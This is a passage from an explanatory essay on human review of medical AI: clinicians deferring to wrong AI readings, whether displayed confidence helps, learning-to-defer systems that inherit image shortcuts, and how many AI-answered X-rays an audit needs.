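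Filippo Pesapane, who led the Milan study, advises radiologists to form their own reading before they look at the AI's output (Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). His trial only weakly supports this. When readers recorded their own rating first, they still changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as they followed a wrong AI rating shown before they gave their own. Recording a first reading is still useful because it preserves a correct judgement that might otherwise be lost once the reader sees the AI's rating.

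### Would a doctor fall for a ruler?

There is a good argument that people should catch many errors caused by rulers, ink or side markers. A dermatologist knows that purple ink is not a symptom. When the Heidelberg classifier gave a benign mole a score of 0.981 because of the ink beside it, a dermatologist could have caught the error by seeing that the mole looked harmless, without working out what caused the score.

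None of the trials above tested this directly, but some evidence suggests that specialists can resist wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists who were right at first kept their answer in 85.6% of cases where the AI disagreed. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 10.0% of cases, so they seem to have resisted wrong advice mostly because they tended to reject advice in general.

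A Stockholm hospital's breast screening programme used an AI system as a third reader beside two radiologists. According to DOTmed, clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, even though the AI's flags more often turned out to be cancer. Radiologists who distrust the AI will dismiss many false alarms, whatever causes them, but they will also dismiss some cancers.

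The Michigan trial is the best reason to doubt that reviewers will notice when a model relies on an irrelevant cue, because bone density is plainly irrelevant to pneumonia. But those cases were difficult, and the clinicians were right only 73% of the time on their own. Reviewers may defer to a model mainly when they are already unsure. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) tested doctors on images of the oesophagus and found that those who wrongly changed their decisions to follow the AI tended to be less confident. If that holds more widely, a doctor would overrule a false alarm caused by a ruler when the mole is obviously harmless, but might accept one when the mole is borderline.

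Knowing that a cue is irrelevant also doesn't help reviewers when the cue's absence causes the error. If a model misses a collapsed lung because there is no chest drain, nothing in the image alerts the reviewer to the shortcut.

### Does it help to show the model's confidence?

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies of the larynx, once alone and once with AI, in random order. The screen showed the AI's diagnosis, its confidence as a percentage, and a label marking that confidence as high or low.

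The AI helped the pathologists overall. They found 88.8% of invasive cancers with it and 82.7% without it. The benefit came from slides where the AI had high confidence. On those, the pathologists' agreement with the expert diagnosis rose from 0.73 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, while on the others it barely changed. Displayed confidence should have this effect, as long as the confident answers are right.

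Pathologists using the AI still missed a cancer 35 times, and in 19 of these cases the AI had missed it too. Those 19 errors involved six slides, and the AI had marked its answer "low confidence" on all of them. Less experienced pathologists followed it anyway. On four of the six slides, pathologists had found the cancer when they worked alone. A referral system that withheld its answer would have sent them the same slides without the misleading suggestion, so abstaining may be safer than giving an answer marked "low confidence".

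The study contained few confident errors. The AI called three precancerous lesions invasive cancer, two of them with high confidence. The pathologists corrected all three, but they also overruled the AI on several cancers it had identified correctly with high confidence.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians on breast ultrasound images with a model that was right 81% of the time. When the model displayed less than 90% confidence, clinicians trusted it less and took longer. When it displayed 90% or more, their accuracy was 1.5 points lower than when they saw no confidence score, which the researchers attribute to overreliance. The evidence for that is weak, because everyone went through the conditions in the same order and the images differed between conditions, since the model's confidence depended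 on the image. They also report a much larger drop of 8.7 points for low confidence as statistically insignificant.

### Can a deferral rule learn the same shortcut?

A confidence threshold takes no account of how good the reviewer is. Learning to defer tries to fix this by training a second component, the rejector, to choose between the model and a person. Developers train it on cases for which they have both the right answer and a person's answer. As *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) explains, the decision compares two probabilities for each input x. When mistakes by the model and the person are equally costly, the system should defer if

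P(person is right | x) > P(model is right | x).

*Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on learning to defer, illustrates the method's advantage over learning to abstain with data on criminal defendants. When the human decision-maker was biased, models that learned to defer changed how often they deferred for each group, but models that only learned to abstain did not adapt.

The comparison depends on accurate probabilities, which a shortcut can distort. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of X-rays, whatever the lung and marker indicate. The ideal model is 98.3% likely to be right when the two features agree and 86.4% likely when they disagree. The rejector therefore defers when they disagree, as a threshold of 0.9 would, and the same 125 errors go unreviewed. If the radiologist is right only 85% of the time, the rejector never defers, and all 500 errors go unreviewed.

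When the system moves to the hospital where the marker is right half the time, the features agree on 5,000 of 10,000 X-rays, and the model gets 1,250 of these wrong. The radiologist would get only 500 wrong, but the rejector still relies on the 98.3% accuracy figure for the model and never sends her these X-rays. The theory often leaves out such shifts. For example, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares deferral rules under a fixed deployment distribution, meaning that the mix of cases does not change.

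A rejector can still improve on a model's own confidence, even for the marker-only model, whose confidence never varies. A rejector that also used the lung could learn that this model is right only 86.4% of the time when the lung disagrees with the marker, and send those X-rays to the radiologist. But it would have to learn the feature that the model did not learn, and the same preference for easy cues could affect its training.

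*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. Ordinary learning to defer was also right 92.0% of the time. A version that could also show the AI's answer to the radiologist reached 97.5%.

The best rejector received only the name of the disease and the AI's output, not the X-ray. Adding general image features lowered its accuracy to 93.1%. Such a rejector can learn that the AI is better at detecting an enlarged heart than some other condition, but it cannot notice a misleading marker on a particular X-ray. On two larger datasets, ordinary learning to defer did beat both the AI and the radiologists. But the team simulated the AI for those datasets by flipping correct answers at random, at a different rate for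 each disease, so its errors were unrelated to cues in the images.

Deferral can also change how well people perform. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all cases, those cases included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. In a separate experiment, 226 people sorted 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into two types. When one type dominated, people became less accurate on that type, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. A person's accuracy on ordinary cases may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred ones.

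### How many answered cases should people audit?

A referral system needs some way to find errors among the answers that nobody reviews. The simplest is to draw answered cases at random and have someone diagnose them again. If a share p of the answers is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the audit needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. At the original hospital, 1.72% of the X-ray model's confident answers are wrong, so the audit needs 173 cases. At the hospital where the marker is right half the time, 25% are wrong and 11 cases are enough.

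Finding one error does not show that anything has changed, because the original hospital has errors too. An audit of 11 cases there would find at least one error 17% of the time. A better rule would be to audit 20 cases and investigate if at least two are wrong. That would raise a false alarm at the original hospital less than 5% of the time and detect the problem at the other hospital about 98% of the time.

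The audit measures the error rate but leaves most of the errors uncorrected. Auditing 173 of the 7,250 answered X-rays would correct about three of the 125 errors. If the auditors found no errors, they could be 95% confident only that the true error rate was below about 1.7%.

These calculations also depend on several assumptions:

- The sample is random. Doctors tend to re-examine cases that look odd or turn out badly, and an error rate among those cases says little about the rest. Each hospital also needs its own sample. If one clinic in a group of ten equally busy sites had the 25% error rate, an audit of 11 cases across the group would include about one of its X-rays.
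- The reference answer is reliable. If the auditors' own diagnoses were wrong 2% of the time, they would report more false errors than there were real ones at the original hospital. For skin lesions, the best reference is a biopsy, but doctors rarely take one from a mole that a classifier has confidently called benign.
- The auditor recognises the errors. If auditors noticed only half of them, the 173 cases would become about 350, and the 11 would become 23. Auditors should therefore diagnose each case before they see the model's answer, which could sway them.

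Referred cases can also reveal the problem if the system records the answer it would have given. This takes almost no extra work, because radiologists diagnose those X-rays anyway. The X-ray model's withheld answers are wrong 13.6% of the time at the original hospital and 75% of the time at the hospital with the unreliable marker, a difference the radiologists would soon see. The marker-only model refers no cases, so this check would again give no warning.
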